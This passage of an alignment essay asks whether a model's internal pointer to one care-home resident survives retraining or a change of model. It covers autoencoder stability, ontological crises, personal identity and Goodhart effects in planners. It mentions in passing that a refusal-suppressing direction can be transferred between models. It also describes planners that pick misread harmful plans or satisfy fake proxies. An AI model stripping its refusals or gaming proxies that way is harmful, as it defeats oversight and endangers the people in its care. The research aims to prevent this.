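The tool's reliability also depends heavily on how long it trains and how many entries it has. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 15 per cent of entries were stable after an autoencoder had trained on 50 million tokens, and 76 per cent after a billion. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between seeds fell as they added entries. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a 93.3 per cent match between seeds with 15 entries, but a dictionary that small will not have an entry for an individual person such as Ana.

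Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found a less worrying explanation for many of the failures. On average, an entry reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. The entries that almost never reappeared contributed little to the network's predictions, and many responded to fragments of words or punctuation. As a group, though, such entries covered much the same region of the activation space in every run. Similarly, two surveyors can describe the same field using different directions, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west. Researchers who can't find Ana's old feature might still find the small group of directions that contained it.

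Testing whether the network itself is stable requires training it again. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards Universality* and tracked how much of the difference came from the tool. They ran a million tokens through two networks and, for every feature in Pythia-160M, found the feature in the other dictionary whose activity correlated with it best.

| What changed | Average best correlation |
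|---|---|
| Only the autoencoder's seed | 0.81 |
| The network too: Pythia-160M trained again with another seed | 0.76 |
| The architecture too: Mamba, which doesn't use attention | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect 1 comes from the autoencoder. Retraining the network takes off another 0.05, and changing the architecture takes off only 0.02 more. Individual neurons, by contrast, hardly matched between Pythia and Mamba.

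The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single word, prefix or punctuation mark. More complex features usually correlated between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues point out that two such features may share a theme and still respond most strongly to different examples. A feature for a person who is referred to by a name, a room number and a pronoun is surely closer to the complex kind.

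Broader comparisons of retrained networks also find a good deal of stability. *PolyPythias* (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes with ten seeds each and found their performance and internal representations largely consistent, with some exceptions. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale structure in four small language models. But the exceptions may matter most to anyone looking for one old woman in a model. *Convergent Learning* (2015) reported that image networks trained from different starting points shared a core of features, but some rare features appeared in one network and not in another.

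### When a larger dictionary divides or hides a feature

Dictionary size creates two further problems, even if the network stays the same. In *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones. A small dictionary might have an entry for Ana, while a larger one has "Ana at meals", "Ana in pain" and "Ana's family visiting". No single new entry matches the old one, although the new entries together may represent everything it did.

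*Absorption* is harder to notice because the general entry still exists but is inactive in places where it should be active. Paulo and Belrose give the example of an entry for words starting with L and another for "lion". On the word "lion", only the specific entry may be active. Training encourages this because it penalises the number of active entries. Suppose the activations contain both "this is Ana" and "this is a physiotherapy session". Two separate entries would add two units to the penalty, while a single entry for "Ana in physiotherapy" would add one and rebuild the activations just as well.

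The carer might then find the "Ana" entry active in all of a hundred ordinary test sentences and rely on it. If the specific entry replaces it during physiotherapy, a rule that protects Ana only when her entry is active would stop protecting her there. Checking the network's answers wouldn't reveal the gap, because the network still represents her. Paulo and Belrose found no sign of absorption in their autoencoders, but the existing test for it wasn't designed for the kind they had trained.

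### Larger models and different families

*Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) directly compares how models of different sizes represent people's first names. It covers 7,460 names and 17 models, and looks at the input representations, before any layer has processed the text. It uses a measure called CKA, which compares two models' patterns of similarity between names and has a maximum of 1. If one model represents "Emily" as very similar to "Emma" and unlike "Viktor", a high score means that the other model does too.

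| Comparison | CKA |
|---|---|
| Gemma 12B and Gemma 27B | 0.90 |
| Aya 8B and Aya 32B | 0.87 |
| Average within a family of models | 0.69 |
| Average between families | 0.54 |

Model size apparently matters less than model family. But the comparison covers only names that are a single token in all the models, which excludes more than 98 per cent of the nearly half a million names on the full list. "Emily" is one token in some models where "Emilee" takes two. Among the more common names, 65 per cent of those associated with white men were single tokens in at least one of the 12 tokenizers that Nayeem and Rafiei examined, compared with only 12 per cent of those associated with Black women. The stability of the excluded names is unknown, and stable representations of names wouldn't establish that representations of people are stable.

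Other results on size are mixed. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) found that an entity's mention is generally easier to recover from its internal representation in larger models. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) found time-related variables in all five Qwen3 models it examined, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but their organisation didn't get steadily clearer or worse with size. This result doesn't provide a way to map one model's variables to another's.

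Huh and colleagues made a more ambitious claim in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that all capable models are converging on the same representation. They argued that models with different designs, training data and even types of input (text or images) become more alike as they improve, because they are all modelling the same world. If so, pointers should get easier to carry over from one generation of models to the next.

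*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) disputes part of the evidence for convergence. Wide networks get higher similarity scores by chance. Deep networks do too when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, because two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs and two 80-layer models offer 6,400. The paper corrects for both effects by comparing each score with the scores that shuffled data produce. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappears, but models still agree about neighbours, the few items most similar to a given one. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far away they are.

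That difference could affect whether a rule still identifies Ana correctly. Suppose that in the old model, descriptions of Ana under sedation lie 1 unit from her usual position and descriptions of Ruth lie 2 units away. A rule that counts everything within 1.5 units as Ana classifies both correctly. If the distances in the new model are 1.8 and 2, the neighbours are in the same order, but the rule no longer counts descriptions of Ana under sedation as Ana.

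Researchers can also learn a translation between two models whose representations differ. *Canonical Face Embeddings* (2021) studied linear maps between face-recognition networks, which are among the few networks that compare individual people. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) learns maps between language models, and lets each layer of one correspond to several layers of the other. To use one model's intervention on a second model, it maps the second model's activation into the first, applies the intervention there, and maps the resulting change back. With this method, a direction that suppresses refusals in one model can do so in another. Refusing is a very general behaviour with plenty of examples, so a direction for one individual would be a much harder test.

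Jha and colleagues proposed a method in 2025 that translates between embedding spaces without paired examples. Such a method relies almost entirely on the shape of the two spaces. If Ana and Ruth are nearly interchangeable in that shape, as two old women in the same care home might be, swapping them would barely change it. The translation could then be excellent overall and still map Ana in one space to Ruth in the other.

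### High averages and rare cases

Suppose the direction for "this is Ana" in the new model has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the translated old one. The two directions are then about 8 degrees apart. If activations follow a bell curve that is the same in every direction and centred on the dividing line, the old and new lines will classify 4.5 per cent of all cases differently. These differences are concentrated near the old line. They make up 41 per cent of the 5 per cent of cases closest to it, and less than 3 per cent of the rest.

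A survey of ordinary cases might never notice. Suppose someone compares two candidate systems on 10,000 cases, of which 100 are borderline.

| Candidate | Correct on 9,900 ordinary cases | Correct on 100 borderline cases | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99.5% | 40% | 98.9% |
| Second | 98.5% | 95% | 98.5% |

The first candidate wins on the average, although it gets most of the borderline cases wrong.

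Training has the same bias, because it rewards a network for its average performance, and people who appear rarely in the data are a small part of that average. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025), small language models trained on short biographies of invented people could answer questions sooner in training about those whose biographies appeared more often. By the end of training, the difference had mostly gone. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) used a similar set-up to study training with 4-bit numbers, and found that this slows the learning of rare facts in a way the average error doesn't show. A supplier could switch to 4-bit training to save money, see the usual average error, and not realise that the new system had learned less about people like Ana.

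Autoencoders have a similar weakness with rarely active features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that their unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones. A feature specific to one resident would be active far less often than either group.

### A proposal for a direct test

None of these studies settles whether a pointer to one person survives a change of model. Nobody seems to have run the test proposed below.

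1. **Write the cases before examining either model.** Ordinary cases would include Ana by name, "the lady in room 6", Ana in a new cardigan, and passages about Ruth. Borderline cases would include a new resident also called Ana, a visit from her lookalike sister, a recording of her voice, Ana under sedation, and Ana an hour after her death. Several people should agree on the right answers in advance, and set aside the cases on which they can't agree.
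2. **Locate the variable in the old model.** Train a probe on some of the ordinary cases, keep the rest for testing, and compare it with a classifier that sees only the wording. Then change the variable and check that the answers about Ana change while those about Ruth stay the same.
3. **Carry it to the new model.** Learn a translation between the two models' activations from texts that don't mention Ana, and use it to move the old probe. Separately, train a fresh probe on the new model with the same ordinary cases.
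4. **Score ordinary and borderline cases separately.** Repeat the whole procedure with several seeds for the probes and the translation, so that instability in the tools doesn't look like a change in the network.

Comparing the translated probe with the fresh one helps to locate a failure on the borderline cases.

| Translated probe | Fresh probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The pointer carried over |
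| Wrong | Right | The new model has the distinction, but the translation lost it |
| Right | Wrong | The fresh probe learned a shortcut that works only on ordinary cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | The new model may not draw the distinction, or not in a form that these probes can read |

Even if both probes are right, researchers would have to repeat the intervention in the new model, because it might represent Ana correctly without using the information.

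The number of borderline cases also matters. If a pointer gets 20 out of 20 cases right, its true error rate could still be as high as 14 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence). Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 cases without a mistake. It would be hard to write 300 distinct borderline cases about one woman, so the test would probably have to include many people.

Invented people would be a sensible place to start. Researchers could write biographies for several thousand, give some of them the same name, and control how often each appears in training. They could then train small networks of several sizes and seeds, and measure how often a person has to appear before the pointer to them reliably carries over from one network to another. The cases about sedation and death would be less convincing with invented people, because the network would learn about them only from text.

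## When the new model has no single match for a person

When we test whether a pointer to Ana has survived, we assume that the new model contains one correct match for her. It may contain no match, or several equally good ones. It may also contain a single match that works in ordinary cases but fails in unusual ones, and a system that searches through many plans will encounter many unusual cases.

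### Moving a goal to a new model

An agent has an *ontological crisis* when it adopts a new model of the world and its goal, defined in the old model's terms, no longer has a definite meaning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) presents an early method for resolving these crises. In one of its examples, an agent has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Like the goal of Yudkowsky's diamond machine, this goal is defined in terms of atoms, and the agent then switches to a quantum model that may not include atoms at all.

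Suppose the agent's goal gives a score U₀ to every state in the old model. De Blanc looks for a map F that translates states of the new model into states of the old one. The translation can be uncertain, so F(o | s) is the probability that new state s corresponds to old state o. The score of a new state is the average over the old states it might correspond to:

U₁(s) = Σ F(o | s) × U₀(o)

To choose F, de Blanc also looks for a second map, G, from the old model to the new one. For any action, the agent can predict the result directly in the new model, or it can translate its state into the old model with F, predict the result there, and translate that back with G. The two predictions should agree as closely as possible. The same should hold when starting from the old model, and matching states should produce the same sensor readings. De Blanc measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler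 divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q), where p is a model's own probability and q is the probability obtained through translation, so it is zero when the two agree. A program then adjusts F and G to make the total divergence as small as it can.

In his example, a robot believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers there are five positions. The first row of scores below is for this goal, and the second row is for a robot that wanted to stand in the second position.

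| New position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old position it matches | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Score if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score if the goal was old position 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The goal of reaching the right end is unchanged, but the other goal has become vaguer because the robot now gets half the reward for standing in the middle.

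The method compares only how the models behave, so it can miss a serious mistake. Suppose an old care system has two states, "Ana is here" and "the room is empty", and a heat sensor that reads warm or cold. The new system has a third state, in which the room is empty but someone has left the radiator on. For simplicity, assume that states never change and the system can only wait. The best map then translates the radiator state as "Ana is here", because the sensor reads warm in both. If the old system valued Ana's presence, the new one places the same value on an empty room with the radiator on.

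The total disagreement between the two models is 2 bits, but this isn't a reliable warning that the map is wrong. If the three new states were "Ana is sitting", "Ana is lying down" and "the room is empty", the calculation and the disagreement would be the same, even though the map would be right. De Blanc deliberately makes the map independent of the states' names, so the method can't distinguish a harmless refinement from the discovery that the old variable had been counting radiators.

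The map also keeps the old model's coarseness. Suppose the old system rated pain from 0 to 9 and the new one rates it from 0 to 99, with ten new levels for each old one. Easing Ana's pain from 49 to 40 would count as no improvement, while easing it from 40 to 39 would count as a full step. An uncertain map could smooth out the steps, but the best-fitting map is not guaranteed to do so.

De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and left open what to do when an agent's sensors change. The method also returns its best map even when nothing in the new model matches, so it would translate a goal about ghosts into a goal about something else.

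### Three proposals for when nothing matches

Vanessa Kosoy would avoid translating between successive models. Her agent starts with a fixed model of the things it values, which scores each state but leaves open much of how states change. Every hypothesis the agent can consider has to be a more detailed version of this model, with its own map back to it. A hypothesis about quantum fields, for instance, would have to include a rule for which arrangements of the fields count as a person. The agent can then revise its physics any number of times, because the scores stay attached to the fixed model.

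In a discussion with Abram Demski, Kosoy said that caring about people comes with a model of what a person is. She said the model has many free parameters, and anything that fits it for some values of those parameters is a person. Demski doubted that such a model would be easy to write down. Kosoy agreed, and said she was claiming only that something like it exists.

Kosoy's proposal doesn't by itself solve the problem with the radiator. One hypothesis could count the warm, empty room as containing Ana and another could count it as empty, while both predicted the same sensor readings, so no observation would decide between them. Kosoy lists this kind of ambiguity among the questions her framework leaves open.

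Wentworth thinks a general method for matching variables between models probably exists. He thinks it should report an error in cases like the ghosts instead of returning a wrong match. If high-level concepts are as natural as he believes, errors should be fairly rare, but he accepts that there is no obviously correct way to handle them.

Stopping to ask the carer is a good response if the system was about to adjust the heating, but a bad one if it is halfway through lifting Ana out of the bath. The translator also has to detect that something is wrong, and the 2 bits of disagreement show that this can be difficult. According to the reference entry *ontological crisis*, changes in an AI's ontology could go undetected until they cause trouble.

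Demski agrees that the system should fail gracefully when no good translation exists, but he objects to any rule that researchers impose from outside. How to carry on after a concept breaks down is, in his view, one of the things people have preferences about. In a follow-up that is also called *The Pointers Problem*, he develops Wentworth's ghost example to explain why. He imagines a society in which nearly everyone tries to keep the ghosts of their ancestors happy, and justifies honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives in those terms. If its members learned that there were no ghosts, they might react in several ways:

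- They could keep their values and drop the explanation.
- They could drop everything they had justified by ghosts, which would leave them with pleasures such as dancing.
- They could try to work out which values they would have held anyway and which ones the belief in ghosts had distorted.

An AI might be able to predict how people would first react to the crisis. But Demski argues that the people themselves might not trust that reaction and would want help thinking about it. He wants the AI to learn what resolution they would endorse, which may differ from how they would actually behave.

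Demski would apply the same standard to beliefs. A *prior* is the set of beliefs someone starts with before seeing the evidence. If an AI has learned a person's goals perfectly but is convinced that the moon is made of blue cheese, it may make plans that she has good reason to distrust. Demski therefore wants the AI to start from her prior as well as her goals. If her prior would lead her to trust the AI's scientific model, it would lead the AI to trust that model too, so she would lose nothing. When he suggested something similar before, readers objected that human beliefs are often irrational. He now means the prior that people would endorse on reflection.

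Demski also describes what success would look like. Suppose people want to cure depression, and an AI understands all the linked symptoms but has no single variable for depression. People should have reason to believe that its estimates follow the truth about depression, perhaps better than their own do. Most of us already trust a leading psychiatrist in this way. The AI shouldn't adopt people's cruder model or try to convince them that depression has gone. The carer could hold the new system to the same standard for Ana's pain, even if it has no variable called "pain".

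This account is the most convincing description of the right answer, but it gives the least guidance on how to compute that answer. In 2012, Wei Dai raised a related difficulty, arguing that people haven't really translated their values into modern physics. They keep their old concepts and add a few rules for using physics when needed, so they never have to decide which patterns of particles make up pain, or themselves. If he is right, an AI that studies how people have handled ontological crises will find few completed examples. Kosoy would have the AI learn how people's preferences change over time, without expecting those changes to follow from a theory of rationality. This pattern of change seems easier to learn, but it would include changes that people regret.

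### Copies, halves and emulations

Sometimes a search finds too many candidates. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys his body, and builds an exact copy on Mars from new atoms. On a *bodily* account of personal identity, the traveller has died, because a person lasts only as long as the same body, or enough of the same brain. On a *psychological* account, he has arrived, because a person lasts as long as a continuous chain of memories, intentions and character does.

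The two accounts almost always agree in a care home, but they come apart in some of these cases:

| What happens to Ana | Bodily account | Psychological account |
|---|---|---|
| Her body gradually replaces its atoms | Still Ana | Still Ana |
| Severe dementia erases her memories and character | Still Ana | Perhaps no longer Ana |
| A machine destroys her body and builds a copy | Ana is dead | The copy is Ana |
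| A machine copies her and leaves her body intact | The original is Ana | Both continue her memories and character |
| After her death, a computer runs an emulation of her brain | Ana is dead | The emulation may be Ana |
| Surgeons put each half of her brain into a new body | Both have an equal claim | Both have an equal claim |

In Parfit's version of the last case, each half of Ana's brain carries enough memory and character to support a whole mental life. Call the two resulting women Left and Right. If both are Ana, they should be the same person, but they can sit in different rooms and think different thoughts. If only one of them is Ana, nothing explains which. If neither is, then Ana has ceased to exist because both transplants worked, although most people would say she had survived if only one had worked.

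Parfit concluded that we could know everything that had happened and still have no answer to which woman is Ana. He thought psychological connection is what we should care about, and Ana would have it with both women. Some philosophers disagree and keep looking for a further fact that settles such cases. But if Parfit is right, even searching a world model that included every molecule and every memory would not find the answer, so someone has to decide what the pointer should do.

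The decision has practical consequences. Suppose a system scores comfort as 1 and pain as 0, and its old goal was Ana's comfort.

| How the system reads "Ana" | Left comfortable, Right in pain | Both comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Either woman will do | 1 | 1 |
| The average of the two | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both must be comfortable | 0 | 1 |
| Each is a separate person | 1 | 2 |

If helping either woman is enough, the system has no reason to help Right once it has helped Left. If each counts separately and the system adds up their scores, it has a reason to make more copies. De Blanc's map would probably average the two, because both women match the old Ana equally well, just as the middle of the corridor matched two old positions equally well. Averaging seems reasonable for comfort, but it makes little sense for consent. If Left agrees to an operation and Right refuses, averaging would treat each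 of them as having half consented. For consent, it would be safer to treat them as two people from the moment they separate, whatever one thinks about who Ana was.

Gradual replacement creates a different problem. Parfit imagined a range of operations that replace more and more of someone's cells with another person's. If an operation replaces 1 per cent of Ana's cells, the patient is surely still Ana. If it replaces all of them, she surely isn't, but there is no obvious percentage at which she stops being Ana. If the cut-off were 50 per cent, Ana would survive the replacement of 49 per cent of her cells but not 51 per cent, although the two operations are nearly the same.

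If surgeons replaced Ana's neurons one at a time with electronic parts, even the flower criterion would give reasons both for and against including the parts in Ana. They would arrive with fine structure from the factory, which counts against including them, but they would also take over the structure of the neurons they replace, which counts in favour.

One formal theory, Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, does have an implication for emulation. Each of its hypotheses covers both computations and physical states, and different hypotheses can describe the physical states in different ontologies. A mathematical step called the *bridge transform* determines, roughly, which computations a universe runs. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes the underlying philosophy as the view that whether something exists depends on whether a particular computation runs anywhere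 in the universe, in any way. If Ana is a computation in this sense, an emulation that runs it is as much Ana as her brain was.

This would let a pointer survive almost any change in physics. But anyone who holds a bodily account would reject identifying Ana by her computation, and doing so gives no obvious reason to prefer one exact copy of her to another. Kosoy has also said it is unclear whether the physicalist theory can reasonably be applied to humans.

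### Pointers that become ambiguous as a model learns

A new model can have several matches for one person just because it has learned finer distinctions. A simple model might use one variable, "Ana", for the resident of room 6, the body in the bed, the person who writes the messages, and the woman the carer has in mind. A better model could have a separate variable for each. The old pointer fitted all four equally well, so its past use doesn't determine which one it should follow when Ana changes rooms or her grandson borrows her tablet.

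One alignment researcher compares this to a conversation with an eighteenth-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls because he is deciding whether to eat meat. A modern listener might explain that his question is about suffering or moral status, but he would probably walk away before she finished. She could instead answer "yes" or "no" to what he seems to be asking. Either way, she has to choose what "soul" refers to, even though nothing matches the concept exactly.

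The researcher's more technical worry is about plans to find a concept inside a trained model and direct the model's planning towards it. A model learns each concept only as precisely as its training requires. If its concept of a person is blurred when someone points the planning at it, the goal will be blurred too. He suggests pointing the planning at the concept throughout training, so that the concept sharpens as the model becomes more capable. This requires a good specification of the target from the start, and training on a poor one could be risky.

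A commenter replied that language models have largely solved this problem already. They are built to predict what people mean and will say next, the commenter argued, so they represent human concepts well, including mistaken ones such as souls and vampires. The reply seems right about many everyday ambiguities. If the carer writes "Ana has moved to room 9, keep her warm", a good language model won't heat room 6. But the commenter acknowledged that what a model does with an instruction depends heavily on the rest of its prompt, and the wrong text there can lead it to do the wrong thing. Even an exact model of what people mean by "Ana" also wouldn't settle the case of Left and Right, because people disagree about it.

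A system could try to satisfy several candidates at once. Suppose one plan scores 1 for Ana's body and 0.01 for the continuation of her mind, while another scores 0.5 for both. Adding the scores favours the first plan, 1.01 to 1.00, although it almost completely fails one candidate. Adding the logarithms of the scores strongly favours the second. Another commenter suggested a rule of this kind, and preferred it to judging each plan only by its worst score, because it still rewards a plan that is better for one candidate and no worse for the others. But he doubted that a system could keep track of every possible target, because any uncertainty about the target could quickly produce an enormous number of possibilities.

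### What a planner does with a slightly wrong pointer

Suppose a system has only one candidate for "person", and that candidate is right 99 per cent of the time. That may be good enough for describing what is in a room, but it is much less reassuring when the system searches through plans and discards those that would harm somebody.

Suppose the planner considers 1,000 harmful plans, and its person variable has an independent 1 per cent chance of reading each of them as touching no one. The chance that it misreads at least one is

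1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996 per cent

On average it will misread ten harmful plans as harmless. Whether the planner chooses one of them depends on whether causing harm makes a plan better in other respects. If it doesn't, and there are also 1,000 harmless plans, the planner will pick one of the 10 misread plans out of 1,010 about 1 per cent of the time. But if every harmful plan is cheaper than every harmless one, perhaps because sedating residents costs less than looking after them, a planner that minimises cost will choose a misread plan whenever there is one, which is nearly always.

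This is a case of Goodhart's law, which Demski gives in *The Pointers Problem* as the reason pointers have to be accurate. An approximate measure of what people value is rarely good enough once a powerful system optimises it. Demski thinks even a perfect model of human judgement wouldn't be enough, because the search would favour options that only look good, such as the world in Wentworth's pictures where the genocide stays hidden.

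*[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* explains why a network might learn such a flawed concept. People use some procedure to decide whether a thing is a tree, and a good enough fake can fool it. A network that has to predict people's behaviour needs to model that procedure, mistakes included. It has less use for the corrected concept that people might reach after years of studying biology, if they would ever settle on one. A system that acts to satisfy the procedure could cut down a tree and put up a papier-mâché one. Asking it in plain English for an actual tree doesn't solve the problem, since the system still has to work out what "actual" refers to in its own model. For Ana, the equivalent of the fake tree would be whatever makes the carer think she is comfortable.

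A good enough model makes such errors rare, but their rate has to fall faster than the search widens. The table shows the chance of at least one misreading.

| Chance of misreading each harmful plan | 100 harmful plans | 1,000 harmful plans | 1 million harmful plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99.996% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 1% |

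A more capable system will probably have a better concept of a person and also evaluate more plans, so it could be safer or more dangerous. Tests on ordinary cases, including most measurements of stability after retraining, provide little evidence about errors as rare as one in 100,000.

The estimate also depends on errors being independent. If the 1,000 plans are minor variations on one idea, such as different doses of the same sedative, the model might misread all of them or none. The chance of at least one misreading is then close to 1 per cent, but when the model is wrong, every version of the plan gets through. In practice, errors are probably partly correlated, because the model will tend to make the same mistake on plans that treat people in similar ways. The effective number of independent chances for error is therefore roughly the number of different ways of harming people that the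 planner considers.

Reporting errors, as Wentworth suggests, would also help. If the system flagged 99 of every 100 misreadings for a human to check, the chance of missing at least one among 1,000 independent plans would fall to about 10 per cent. Less thorough optimisation might help more. A reader of *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* suggested that ordinary human concepts may work well enough if a system doesn't optimise very hard, at least while it helps people build something better. The author found this plausible and said he was concerned with extremely superhuman systems. A planner that considered 20 familiar ways of keeping Ana warm, one of them harmful, would have a 1 per cent chance of misreading the harmful one. It would probably also miss some good ideas that a wider search would find.
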